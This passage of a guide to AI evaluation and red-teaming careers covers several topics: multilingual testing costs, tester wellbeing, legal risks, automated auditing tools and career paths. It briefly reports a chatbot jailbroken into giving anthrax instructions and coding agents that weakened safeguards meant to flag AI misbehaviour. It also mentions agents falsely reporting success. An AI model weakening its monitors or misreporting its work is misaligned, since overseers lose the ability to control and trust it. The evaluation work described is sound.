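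Testers who attacked the model about their own group were no more successful than outsiders. A recruiter who can find only a few members of a group should therefore consider asking them to grade before asking them to attack. This applies less when the work is in another language, because the attackers also need to speak it.

STAR's method for settling disagreements is worth copying. Two people grade each conversation on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. If their grades are at least two points apart, a third person reads both explanations and gives a verdict, and the researchers keep all three judgments. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

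Graders' written reasons show the recruiter how to handle a disagreement. Some of STAR's graders disagreed about whether a story with a bigoted character broke the rules, which a clearer instruction could settle. If two graders understand the rule and the answer in the same way but only one finds the answer hateful, the recruiter should keep both verdicts and tell the developer who gave each. If graders agree almost perfectly about religion or slurs, the recruiter has reason to check whether they conferred or all come from the same community.

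An AI grader can't yet replace these people. In the joint test, it disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

### Sending findings back to developers

A developer who can't read Khmer may see nothing wrong with an English translation of an insult. Cohere asked testers for two translations, one that conveyed the intended meaning and one closer to the literal wording, along with the type of harm and whether it was local. Reports should also include the dialect and the graders' reasons. A common failure would be a fix that blocks the reported word but not its other spellings, so a native speaker should also test the fix.

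The scoring rules also determine what developers learn. IMDA wanted short examples for a future benchmark, so in 2024 it capped attempts at three prompts and gave the most points for success with one. It found that 86% of the upheld findings needed only one prompt, a result the scoring encouraged. The cap also meant the exercise couldn't find failures that appear only in long conversations.

Cohere's data is a good reason to pay for local knowledge. Native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and marked 34% of them as locally harmful, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Aakanksha and colleagues used some of these prompts to generate training data for a small model. Training on local harms alone cut the model's harmful answers to universally harmful prompts by about 78%, compared with 66% for training on universal harms alone. This is one result on one model from 2024,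 but it suggests that fixing local problems can make a model safer for everyone.

### What a pool of 54 costs

Earlier projects give a rough idea of scale.

| Project | Date | Languages | People | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (Weidinger and colleagues) | January 2024 | English | 313, of whom 225 attacked the model | 8,360 conversations |
| Cohere (Aakanksha and colleagues) | 2024 | 8 | Paid native speakers | 7,419 prompts |
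| Singapore, in person (IMDA) | November 2024 | 9 | 54 | 1,335 upheld findings |
| Singapore, online (IMDA) | December 2024 | 10 | 308 | 1,887 upheld findings |
| Joint government test (Vij and colleagues) | Published January 2026 | 10 | Teams from nine government bodies | Over 6,000 translated prompts |
| Singapore, second challenge (IMDA) | January 2026 | 13 | More than 80 | Seven apps tested in each language |

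Suppose a company wants to test nine languages for four harms, with three testers for each pairing, which makes 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 slots. If each person covers two harms in one language, the company needs 54 people, or six per language. Four harms form six pairs, so each tester in a language can take a different pair and every harm gets three testers. At ten hours each and $40 an hour, the testers cost $21,600.

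The company also has to train the testers and grade their findings. The next table assumes that each tester submits 20 findings, two graders spend five minutes each on every finding, and a third spends ten minutes on 15% of them. It includes 27 graders and a coordinator for each language, all paid the same hourly rate.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 540 | $21,600 |
| Two hours' training for 54 testers and 27 graders | 162 | $6,480 |
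| First two grades | 180 | $7,200 |
| Third grade | 27 | $1,080 |
| Nine coordinators, ten hours each | 90 | $3,600 |
| Total | 999 | $39,960 |

Testing accounts for only 54% of this total, which excludes recruitment, software and the company's own staff. Adding a second Arabic dialect would require six more testers and another $2,400 before grading.

This budget pays for 15 hours of testing per pairing, which may be enough to find serious failures but not to rank languages. If graders upheld 18 of a pairing's 30 findings, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. The true uncertainty would be greater, because the findings would come from only three people.

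### One person standing for a culture

Neither six Hindi speakers nor a single grader can represent India. IMDA acknowledges that its small national groups may not reflect the diversity of their countries. A report should therefore say, for example, that two testers from Chennai found an answer insulting, not that Indians did. Testers should also be able to refuse questions about their own group. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their marginalisation can easily become transactional.

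Hiring more people doesn't prevent tokenism if none of them can change the project. Drawing on earlier research, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that evaluators often leave affected communities out, or consult them without sharing power over decisions.

Kenya's part in the joint test is a borderline case. Its team graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter, so it had a say in the published results. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) calls the arrangement "extractive collaboration", because Kenya didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Japan, by contrast, ran its own tests in Japanese, and one of its research institutes had created part of the test data. A recruiter can avoid an arrangement like Kenya's by letting local testers change the list of harms and the grading rules, and by showing them a draft of the report.

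### Whether it leads to permanent jobs

The main exercises were short, and many of their participants already worked at universities or research institutes. Some have been invited back. About eight names from the 2024 challenge appear again in 2026, including four of Indonesia's five testers. Two of Japan's 2024 participants also contributed to the joint government test. No organiser appears to have published how many testers later found permanent work in the field.

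Commercial language work also tends to be temporary. For example, Mercor's advert for an English and Swedish speaker offered only a contract, at lower rates than its July advert for a safety red-teamer. IMDA recommends that developers hire or contract organisations with linguistic and cultural skills to audit models and review flagged answers, which would provide steadier work. But it also wants to turn its testers' findings into automated tests, because human testing and grading take a lot of resources.

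A recruiter should therefore give the end date in the advert and offer testers public credit and a named referee. The company could also keep one person per language on a small retainer to retest fixes and report new slang. Five paid hours a month per language, at $40 an hour, would cost $21,600 a year for nine languages, the same as the original testing.

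## Mental health and legal risks of the work

A content moderator reviews hateful or violent material made by other people. A red-teamer testing for the same material has to imagine who would want it, write as that person would, and keep trying until the model produces it. Gillespie and colleagues list harassers, sex traffickers, racists and terrorists among the people a tester may have to impersonate. Getting a model to produce material also carries legal risk, because some material is a crime to produce even as part of a test.

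The psychological risk falls mainly on red-teamers who test for abuse, hatred, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Many others avoid most of it. Someone who hides instructions in a web page to hijack a shopping agent, for example, could go months without reading anything upsetting.

### The argument from other jobs

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing the offender carries a risk separate from the risk of seeing disturbing material. It cites studies of American veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after researchers controlled for how much violence each had seen.

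Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be stressful even though nobody is hurt, citing a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. People who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed physical signs of stress despite knowing she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when participants could only read her replies as text, which is how many red-teamers work. The experiment is also better evidence of stress during a session than of lasting harm.

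The paper then compares parts of the job with four professions. Actors who played patients for medical trainees sometimes developed the symptoms they had been acting, so theatre teachers use "de-roling", a routine for separating the performer from the part. Therapists can lose compassion when similar cases keep coming, and research on social workers recommends giving each worker a varied caseload. Conflict photographers have to look closely at what they document, and some limit their exposure to traumatic images as they would to radiation, with personal rules for when to stop. Content moderators see such material repeatedly, and about 93% of the 188 in one survey had moderate to severe distress.

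These comparisons are useful for finding ways to protect red-teamers, but they can't show how many need protection. Even the hours differ. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who did moderation, data labelling or red-teaming. Of these, 61% worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week, but the median for those who did red-teaming was 15 hours.

### What red-teamers report

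Only nine of those 67 people did any red-teaming, while seven of the 22 people the researchers interviewed did. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and share it with the team. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

Most of the study's figures on symptoms combine all three kinds of work, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common symptoms are among red-teamers. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in the whole group, averaging about 2.6 on a seven-point scale. Pendse and colleagues cite the study and press accounts when they list nightmares and PTSD symptoms among the things red-teamers report. Zhang and colleagues also showed their list of problems to 14 workers in later workshops. Moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own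 values, was among the three problems the workers were least inclined to recognise, though only one of the 14 was an AI tester.

Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, wrote in the Boston Globe about an image of a dead face that they expected to remember for far too long. WBUR (2024) interviewed them and reported that some red-teamers were asking for more support. First-person accounts like theirs show that the work can hurt people, but those who write about it may have had unusually bad experiences.

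In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a South Korean study, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans stereotype as less able. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice and judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful.

The 20 participants' distress rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08, where 0.8 is conventionally large. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem didn't change measurably. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 wanted a longer session, and one felt both hurt and proud when an attack worked. A failed attack could be comforting, because the model's refusal to insult them felt like support.

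The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of playing the attacker from that of reading insults about oneself. The researchers took their last measurements on the same day, so it's unclear how long the distress lasted. They had also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Recruiters who don't screen for trauma might see worse reactions.

AI companies collected some early evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes giving red-teamers clear warnings and telling them to attempt only what they felt able to handle. The company also surveyed workers about the separate task of reviewing attacks, but it sent the survey by hand through a chat channel and got sporadic replies. According to Pendse and colleagues, Anthropic's red-teamers felt positive about the work.

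DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports two pilots in which 120 people attacked a chatbot. None found the work worse for their wellbeing than similar harmless tasks, but all except 14 thought they hadn't seen any harmful language. Of the 209 people who completed another task, 13 (about 6%) reported a worse effect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a figure of 62% for people who labelled toxic text, but it counts each person's worst answer across repeated surveys, which raises the figure.

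Nobody knows what share of red-teamers develop PTSD, depression or lasting sleep problems. An estimate would need a much larger sample, separate results for each type of testing, and follow-up after people leave. The follow-up is especially important because the worst-affected testers may have quit.

### Who gets the distressing tasks

In interviews in China, Ren and colleagues found that students, recent graduates and women often did the red-teaming. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in such positions cannot easily refuse a task.

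One woman said her company's testing of AI-generated pornography passed from men to women. Men who complained of discomfort moved to other work or left, and managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one person, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. A manager can easily check for this pattern by recording who gets which topics and comparing the assignments by seniority, contract type and gender.

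Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. Testers relied on each other or kept quiet, and one felt partly responsible for the harm to colleagues.

### Protecting testers

No published trial appears to have tested any of the following measures on red-teamers against a comparison group.

| Measure | In practice | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before exposure | A list of content types, then a second chance to refuse on the day | Used in the Korean study, but not tested separately |
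| Limits and rotation | A cap on hours, with harmless projects in between | Longer exposure went with poorer sleep in a mixed group of content workers |
| Leaving the role | A separate account for attacks and a fixed routine at the end | Borrowed from theatre |
| Peer support | Paid time to talk with other testers | Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed |
| Therapy | Confidential sessions that contractors can also use | Mixed results among moderators |
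| Declining a topic | No explanation and no loss of pay | Used in the Korean study, but not tested separately |

Suppose a contractor is about to spend four weeks testing how a chatbot responds to talk of suicide. Before the contract starts, the manager should describe the worst material the contractor is likely to see and ask which parts they would rather not do. The contractor shouldn't have to give a reason, because it may be private, such as a bereavement, and having to disclose it would discourage people from refusing.

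The contractor could work in sessions of 90 minutes or less. Red-teamers in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported working a median of 90 minutes at a stretch, though this describes current practice and is not a proven safe limit. A prepared list of attack prompts can also help. One red-teamer found it reassuring to run prompts somebody else had written. After a session, the contractor can log out of the account used for attacks, write down what belonged to the character they played, and do something unrelated before answering ordinary messages.

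Workers should watch for changes in themselves, such as drinking more, sleeping badly or doubting that the job has any point. Managers can watch for missed deadlines and unusual silence, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring wellbeing can become another way of monitoring workers.

The client should pay for an independent therapist who knows this kind of work, not just add a phone number to the contract, and should keep paying for some time after the project ends. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors", meaning outsourced staff. Moderators in other studies feared that counsellors would report them to their employer, or didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. The confidentiality agreement should explicitly let testers discuss their experiences with a therapist and with each other.

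Low use of therapy doesn't prove that people are fine. Organisers of red-teaming events have cited unused on-call therapists as evidence of safety, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that stigma or job insecurity could also explain why people didn't use them. Moderators with access to services had less distress, but those who used the services did not. The therapy may not have helped, or the most distressed moderators may have been the ones who sought it.

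Rotating testers between projects can conflict with using their expertise, since the person who knows most about extremist slang will get the extremist projects. Testers recruited for their experience of prejudice face the same problem. A manager can ask such testers to design the test or grade a sample while others run most of the attacks. If only one person can do the work, a smaller project is safer.

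### Where a test can break the law

Sexual images of children pose the clearest legal risk. In Britain, generating such an image counts as making it. American federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and has no general exception for testers. Canadian law can also cover written material. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, one red-teamer listed child endangerment among the content they had to generate.

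In November 2025, the British government announced plans to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. Anyone without clear legal authority should not try. If a model produces such an image unexpectedly, the tester should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it as evidence, and follow a reporting procedure that the employer's lawyers wrote beforehand.

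Weapons instructions raise separate legal questions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. A hobbyist in Britain who saved the same answer could face questions under the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to hold, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Research can be an excuse, and it is easier to show with a contract and a written test plan. In the United States, teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction is a federal crime if the teacher intends or knows that the information will be used for a violent crime. Export rules may also restrict sending technical details abroad. Testers should keep dangerous answers on the client's secure system and never try out the instructions.

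Computer-misuse laws prohibit accessing systems without permission. Using a hijacked agent to open a stranger's files could violate them, but typing a rude prompt into one's own chatbot account is unlikely to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the main American hacking law, ruling that people don't break it merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and testing a model for racist answers may not qualify as security research.

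Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a specific defence for researchers, and in December 2025 the security minister said the government was looking at adding one. Evaluators who run agents have a further reason to care about computer misuse laws, as the UK AISI incident in July 2026 showed. These laws generally require intent or knowledge, so they treat an accident differently from an attack, but whoever launched the agent may still have to explain what it did on somebody else's server.

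Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a contract matter rather than a crime, and the most likely penalty is losing the account. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits deliberate jailbreaking without its permission, and OpenAI's terms prohibit bypassing its safety measures. A ban can still hurt a freelancer who uses the same account for other clients. The image company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software could closely reproduce scenes from films.

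Confidentiality agreements create risks even for people with permission to test. A tester could break one by showing a jailbreak to a friend, putting a client's name on a CV or sending a finding to another evaluator. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, so it may not protect freelance testers.

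### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It usually treats research within those rules as authorised access, which also gives the researcher a stronger defence against an accusation of hacking. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies should also promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers.

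The protection depends on the programme's scope. OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises for security research, but both keep general jailbreaks out of their main public bounties. When Google launched a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, it also excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report harmful answers through the product instead. Someone whose test falls between two programmes should get permission by email before starting.

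No company can waive other people's rights or the criminal law. If a tester attacks a shopping agent and gains access to a real customer's address, the customer and the shop may both have complaints, whatever the AI company has promised the tester. The company may also decide for itself whether the research was in good faith.

| Tester | Source of permission | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Job duties and written instructions | Work outside the assigned task, sharing findings, illegal material |
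| Invited contractor | Contract that names the systems, dates and methods | Local law, the contractor's own accounts, legal costs if a third party complains |
| Uninvited tester | A published policy, if the test fits it | Account bans, lawsuits, prosecution |

Employees usually have the most protection, because the employer owns the system or has permission to test it, and normally has lawyers to consult. They still risk losing their jobs, as the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals shows. A contractor should ask the client to pay legal costs arising from authorised work and to mark the testing account so that automatic enforcement doesn't close it. Permission from an intermediary isn't enough if the intermediary has no right to authorise attacks on the model.

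Uninvited testers should use test accounts and invented data, and keep a dated record of what they did. They should never demand money in return for silence, since that can lead to an accusation of extortion even if the report is helpful.

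## Which parts of the work AI is taking over

AI models already write test scenarios, carry out attacks, repair broken runs and label transcripts. People still choose what to test, decide how serious a failure is, and deal with the companies and governments involved. They also check the models' work, which is a growing part of the job.

### Writing tests and attacking

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of the writing. One model, the auditor, creates a situation and plays it out with the target model over many turns. It looks for behaviour such as deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update with 70 new starting scenarios and changes meant to keep the target from detecting that it is being tested. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess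 every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri searches widely for bad behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic connected it to Bloom, another of its tools, which tests a few chosen behaviours in much more depth. Anthropic also released an add-on that runs the tests with the instructions and harness a model would have in real use.

A researcher who uses these tools writes fewer scenarios but still has to choose which behaviours to test and check that the scenarios are believable. The choice of auditor also matters, because a weak one may find nothing by trying the wrong things.

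Human red-teamers also direct automated attacks. The Star reports that in the anthrax test at the UK's AI Security Institute, the experts first questioned the chatbot themselves in various ways. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied.

This doesn't show that software attacks better than people. A fair comparison would give both the same target, time and budget, then count the distinct flaws each found, because a thousand rewordings of one idea may expose only one flaw. The large Gray Swan contest of 2025 can't provide that comparison because it banned automation.

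### Running and grading

Agents are good at some of the engineering. OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October 2026 its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). These figures cover AI research in general, but evaluation engineers do similar monitoring when they watch hundreds of runs for crashes.

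Agents also answer questions that colleagues used to answer. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). One team stopped the sessions and spent the time improving its systems.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An evaluation team that lets an agent repair its monitoring software therefore needs a person to approve the changes.

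Models now also do much routine grading. CAISI uses several reviewer models to look for cheating and other faults in its evaluations. Each reviewer gives a score, a confidence rating from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, and CAISI combines the results. This reduces the effect of a mistake made by one reviewer, but not of a mistake they all make. The joint government test found that an AI grader can also be less reliable in some languages than in others, so a team should compare its grades with human grades in each language.

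### Reading transcripts

Reading is probably the task that AI has changed most, because some transcripts are now too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a research project and write a paper. It started 79 sub-agents and generated almost 13 million tokens (word fragments). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all.

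Transect is UK AISI's open-source tool for such cases. The evaluator defines categories of activity, and models divide the run into phases and label them. Transect then places the labels on a timeline, with links to the original passages. In the research run, the labels showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to generate hypotheses, which a reader who saw only the finished paper might have missed.

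Transcript tools can also correct a misleading score. GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a gap of 11.4 points when the research group repeated the test. The group's tool, Docent, found the probable cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions did not mention a time limit.

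On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. That comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, which may also be the hardest, so it doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall. Transluce was demonstrating its own tool and didn't time a person on the same problem. Still, few people could have compared so many failed and successful runs in an hour.

The labels can be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between several models doesn't make a label correct, and that showing it is correct requires a comparison with something like an expert's checked judgement. Transect also labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a story, and that none of this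 shows in the final output.

Evaluators can use the tool's links to check the passages it has flagged, but not to find those it has missed. They should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged passages. If that sample contains the behaviour they were looking for, they can't trust the tool's count.

### Questions, severity and negotiation

People still mostly decide which questions to ask. In OpenAI's September analysis, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, and people still set research priorities and decided whether to release a model. The share of text is a poor measure of influence, though, because a one-page plan can determine a month's work. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, an ICML keynote, describes a similar division of work in evaluation, where experts decide what the test should establish and what counts as success before AI scanners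 search the transcripts.

People's advantage here may not last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report criticised the agents' research judgement. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

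A model can draft a severity rating, but there is little public evidence on how good these ratings are. The right rating often depends on facts outside the transcript, such as which tools attackers already have and whether a laboratory protocol would work. An expert who signs the rating can also be questioned about it later.

Negotiation is even harder to hand over to AI. An agent might have spotted the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI still had to decide how much to trust the outside investigators with, and the two sides then had to agree on what to publish.

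### What OpenAI's 46% measures

The best-known figures on automated research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

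The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so it doesn't include the work they kept, such as choosing a project or arguing with a colleague about what a result means. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from better choices about what to hand over.

Suppose an evaluator works 40 hours a week and gives agents four tasks that would each take three hours. If the agents finish 46% of this work, they save the evaluator about five and a half hours. But if writing the instructions and checking the results takes an hour per task, the net gain is only an hour and a half, or about 4% of the week. If it takes 15 minutes per task, the gain is about 11%. This estimate leaves out any help from failed attempts, which could be considerable, because an agent that gets stuck near the end may need only a hint. Over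 half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September analysis involved at least one human intervention.

Even a large saving of time wouldn't lead directly to job losses. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones fill more of each person's day, and OpenAI expects these to become the bottlenecks. An employer can use the time saved to run more tests or to employ fewer people. The number of workweeks OpenAI spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, while its agents were improving. The company links the growth to new hires, staff moving from other work and the Hugging Face incident, so the growth isn't evidence that automation created the jobs.

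However, in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that some researchers already see agents as a substitute for colleagues.

Anthropic's figure is closer to a share of all work because it weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

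### Fewer junior posts or more work

The employers and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical execution roles to fall within two to five years. People in these roles build and run experiments that somebody else has designed. The interviewees said that senior engineers got more out of coding agents because they could recognise and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and left colleagues to rewrite it. A team short of supervisors might therefore prefer to give the work to an agent that a senior engineer already knows how to direct.

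The forecast is plausible, but it is based on impressions, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its 2024 predictions were. Employers also have a reason to keep some junior posts, since juniors are the main source of future supervisors. But each employer would benefit if another one paid for the training, so the field could still end up with too few supervisors.

There is also a good case that the total amount of work will grow. Capable agents are released more often, each run is longer, and Pilditch and colleagues argue that reviewers' time can't grow at the same rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR estimated separately that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5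 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The EU's testing duties and the American audit commitments add to the demand.

AI-generated research needs checking too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Evaluators could have to do the same kind of checking if agents begin to produce whole test suites and reports.

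Both forecasts could be right. The field might do far more testing and still hire fewer beginners, because an employer can meet much of the demand with computing power and a few experienced reviewers. The institute's October job board listed vacancies for leaders and a senior engineer, which fits that pattern, but this is evidence from only one employer in one month.

### Whether red-teamers still distrust the tools

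In interviews Ren and colleagues published in November 2025, 11 of 15 red-teamers in China had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. They said the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't suit their needs. One, who checked AI-written comments on a social media platform, said a person still needed to judge some content.

Even then, the distrust was only partial. Another participant needed large amounts of convincing false information for a test and found that ChatGPT could produce variants of existing examples without losing quality. The whole red team adopted the method and began to lead exercises that the larger defending team had dominated.

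The finding probably no longer describes what the tools can do. The interviews took place before Petri's 2026 versions and Transect existed, and Anthropic now uses automated audits on every new Claude model. But the complaint about poor fit may well still hold. A tool designed to detect deception won't identify which comments would humiliate a teenager on a particular platform, and a small company may have nobody to adapt it. Nobody appears to have repeated the interviews, so the current level of distrust is unknown.

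The people who build the newest tools share some of the doubt, so Transect and Docent let a reviewer trace how a model reached its conclusion. Red-teamers would now struggle to cover a long agent run without such tools, but they would be of little use as reviewers if they accepted every label.

### What to learn first

A newcomer who expects junior posts to shrink should first learn to find mistakes in an agent's work. This takes enough programming skill to recognise and reject code that runs but measures the wrong thing. One useful exercise is to have an agent build and grade a small evaluation, check its work by hand, and publish both the agent's errors and their own. After that, deep knowledge of a field such as biology or security is more useful than a second programming framework, because it helps them judge how severe a problem is, which is the work agents are least likely to take over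 soon.

Someone who expects the volume of testing to create jobs should start with Inspect and the tools built around it, then practise running many tests cheaply, safely and on time. Employers with a queue of models to test will need people who can keep the testing on schedule, and a beginner can learn this faster than research judgement.

Reading transcripts is the safest place to start for anyone unsure which forecast to believe. It trains the judgement that senior reviewers need, and it helps engineers find problems such as a time limit that made half the runs fail.

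## Where evaluation careers lead

Experienced evaluators can stay in evaluation and run larger projects, move into alignment research, standards, government policy or security, found an organisation, or work on building more capable models. Official biographies document several of these moves, and show people entering evaluation from policy, grantmaking and consulting. They don't show how common any of these moves are.

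### Senior evaluation work

People who move up within evaluation keep using what they know, but they also have to decide what is worth measuring next and supervise the people measuring it. Megan Kinniment, who studied physics, has led METR's task development and its monitoring research, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page. She still likes building prototypes of new evaluations and thinks it's healthy to read transcripts.

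A promotion may not come with a new title. METR's 2026 advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* uses one listing for engineers, scientists and people who want to lead research streams, with pay of $250,000 to $450,000 a year. An engineer who wants the senior version of that job could take one measurement from a vague question to a published result, including deciding when to drop a test that isn't working. Judgement about what to measure is harder to practise. One method is to write down, before each experiment, the expected result and what a surprising one would change, then reread the predictions after six months.

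### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Evaluators bring experimental skill and detailed knowledge of how models misbehave to this work, but most have worked on questions that others chose.

MATS calls people who run experiments on an existing research agenda "Iterators" and people who create new agendas "Connectors". In its late-2025 interviews, technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experimental work. An evaluator who moves to another role mainly to run experiments quickly could therefore find AI taking over their work again.

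Geoffrey Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. He became the British institute's chief scientist. In 2026 he and two members of the institute's alignment team helped found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. His two colleagues already worked on alignment, so their move doesn't show that testers can easily switch to alignment work.

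In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites engineers and experimental researchers who want more rigour to apply. But it doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that competing for experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for beginners elsewhere.

An evaluator can start a research agenda from a finding. Someone who has measured how often a coding agent falsely reports success could ask which kind of training causes the false reports, then plan three experiments, with the later ones depending on earlier results. A two-page plan should include the result that would make the evaluator give up the idea. An alignment researcher's criticism of that plan is probably more useful than another month of experiments.

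### Technical governance and standards

People in technical governance turn knowledge of AI systems into rules, audits and standards. Evaluators know how a test can go wrong, which helps them spot a bad requirement. For example, a rule that a company must test its model "thoroughly" is useless if the company can satisfy it with ten prompts. A rule that specifies the tools and computing budget is clearer, but may be out of date within a year. Evaluators often lack experience in writing text that hostile lawyers will read and in getting competitors to agree on it.

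Evaluators can learn some of this without changing employers. METR has separate policy staff, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. An engineer there could ask to help with one document and follow it through every round of comments. Evaluators elsewhere can respond to a public consultation, then compare the final text with the draft to see which arguments changed it. MATS also has a technical governance track, according to its admissions analysis.

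Mark Latonero worked on the AI Risk Management Framework at NIST, the American standards agency, and later helped lead the White House's AI office. In April 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to lead its international work on testing and standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

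### Government policy

Policy staff need to explain uncertain results in plain words, which good evaluators already do. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a policy gets made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. They also said successful candidates can build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so these findings reflect a small number of opinions.

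Paul Christiano's career is only a weak example of a move into policy, because he kept working on evaluation after he joined the government. He had previously run a team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and launched the evaluation project that became METR. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) page, he joined the US institute to design and conduct tests of advanced models.

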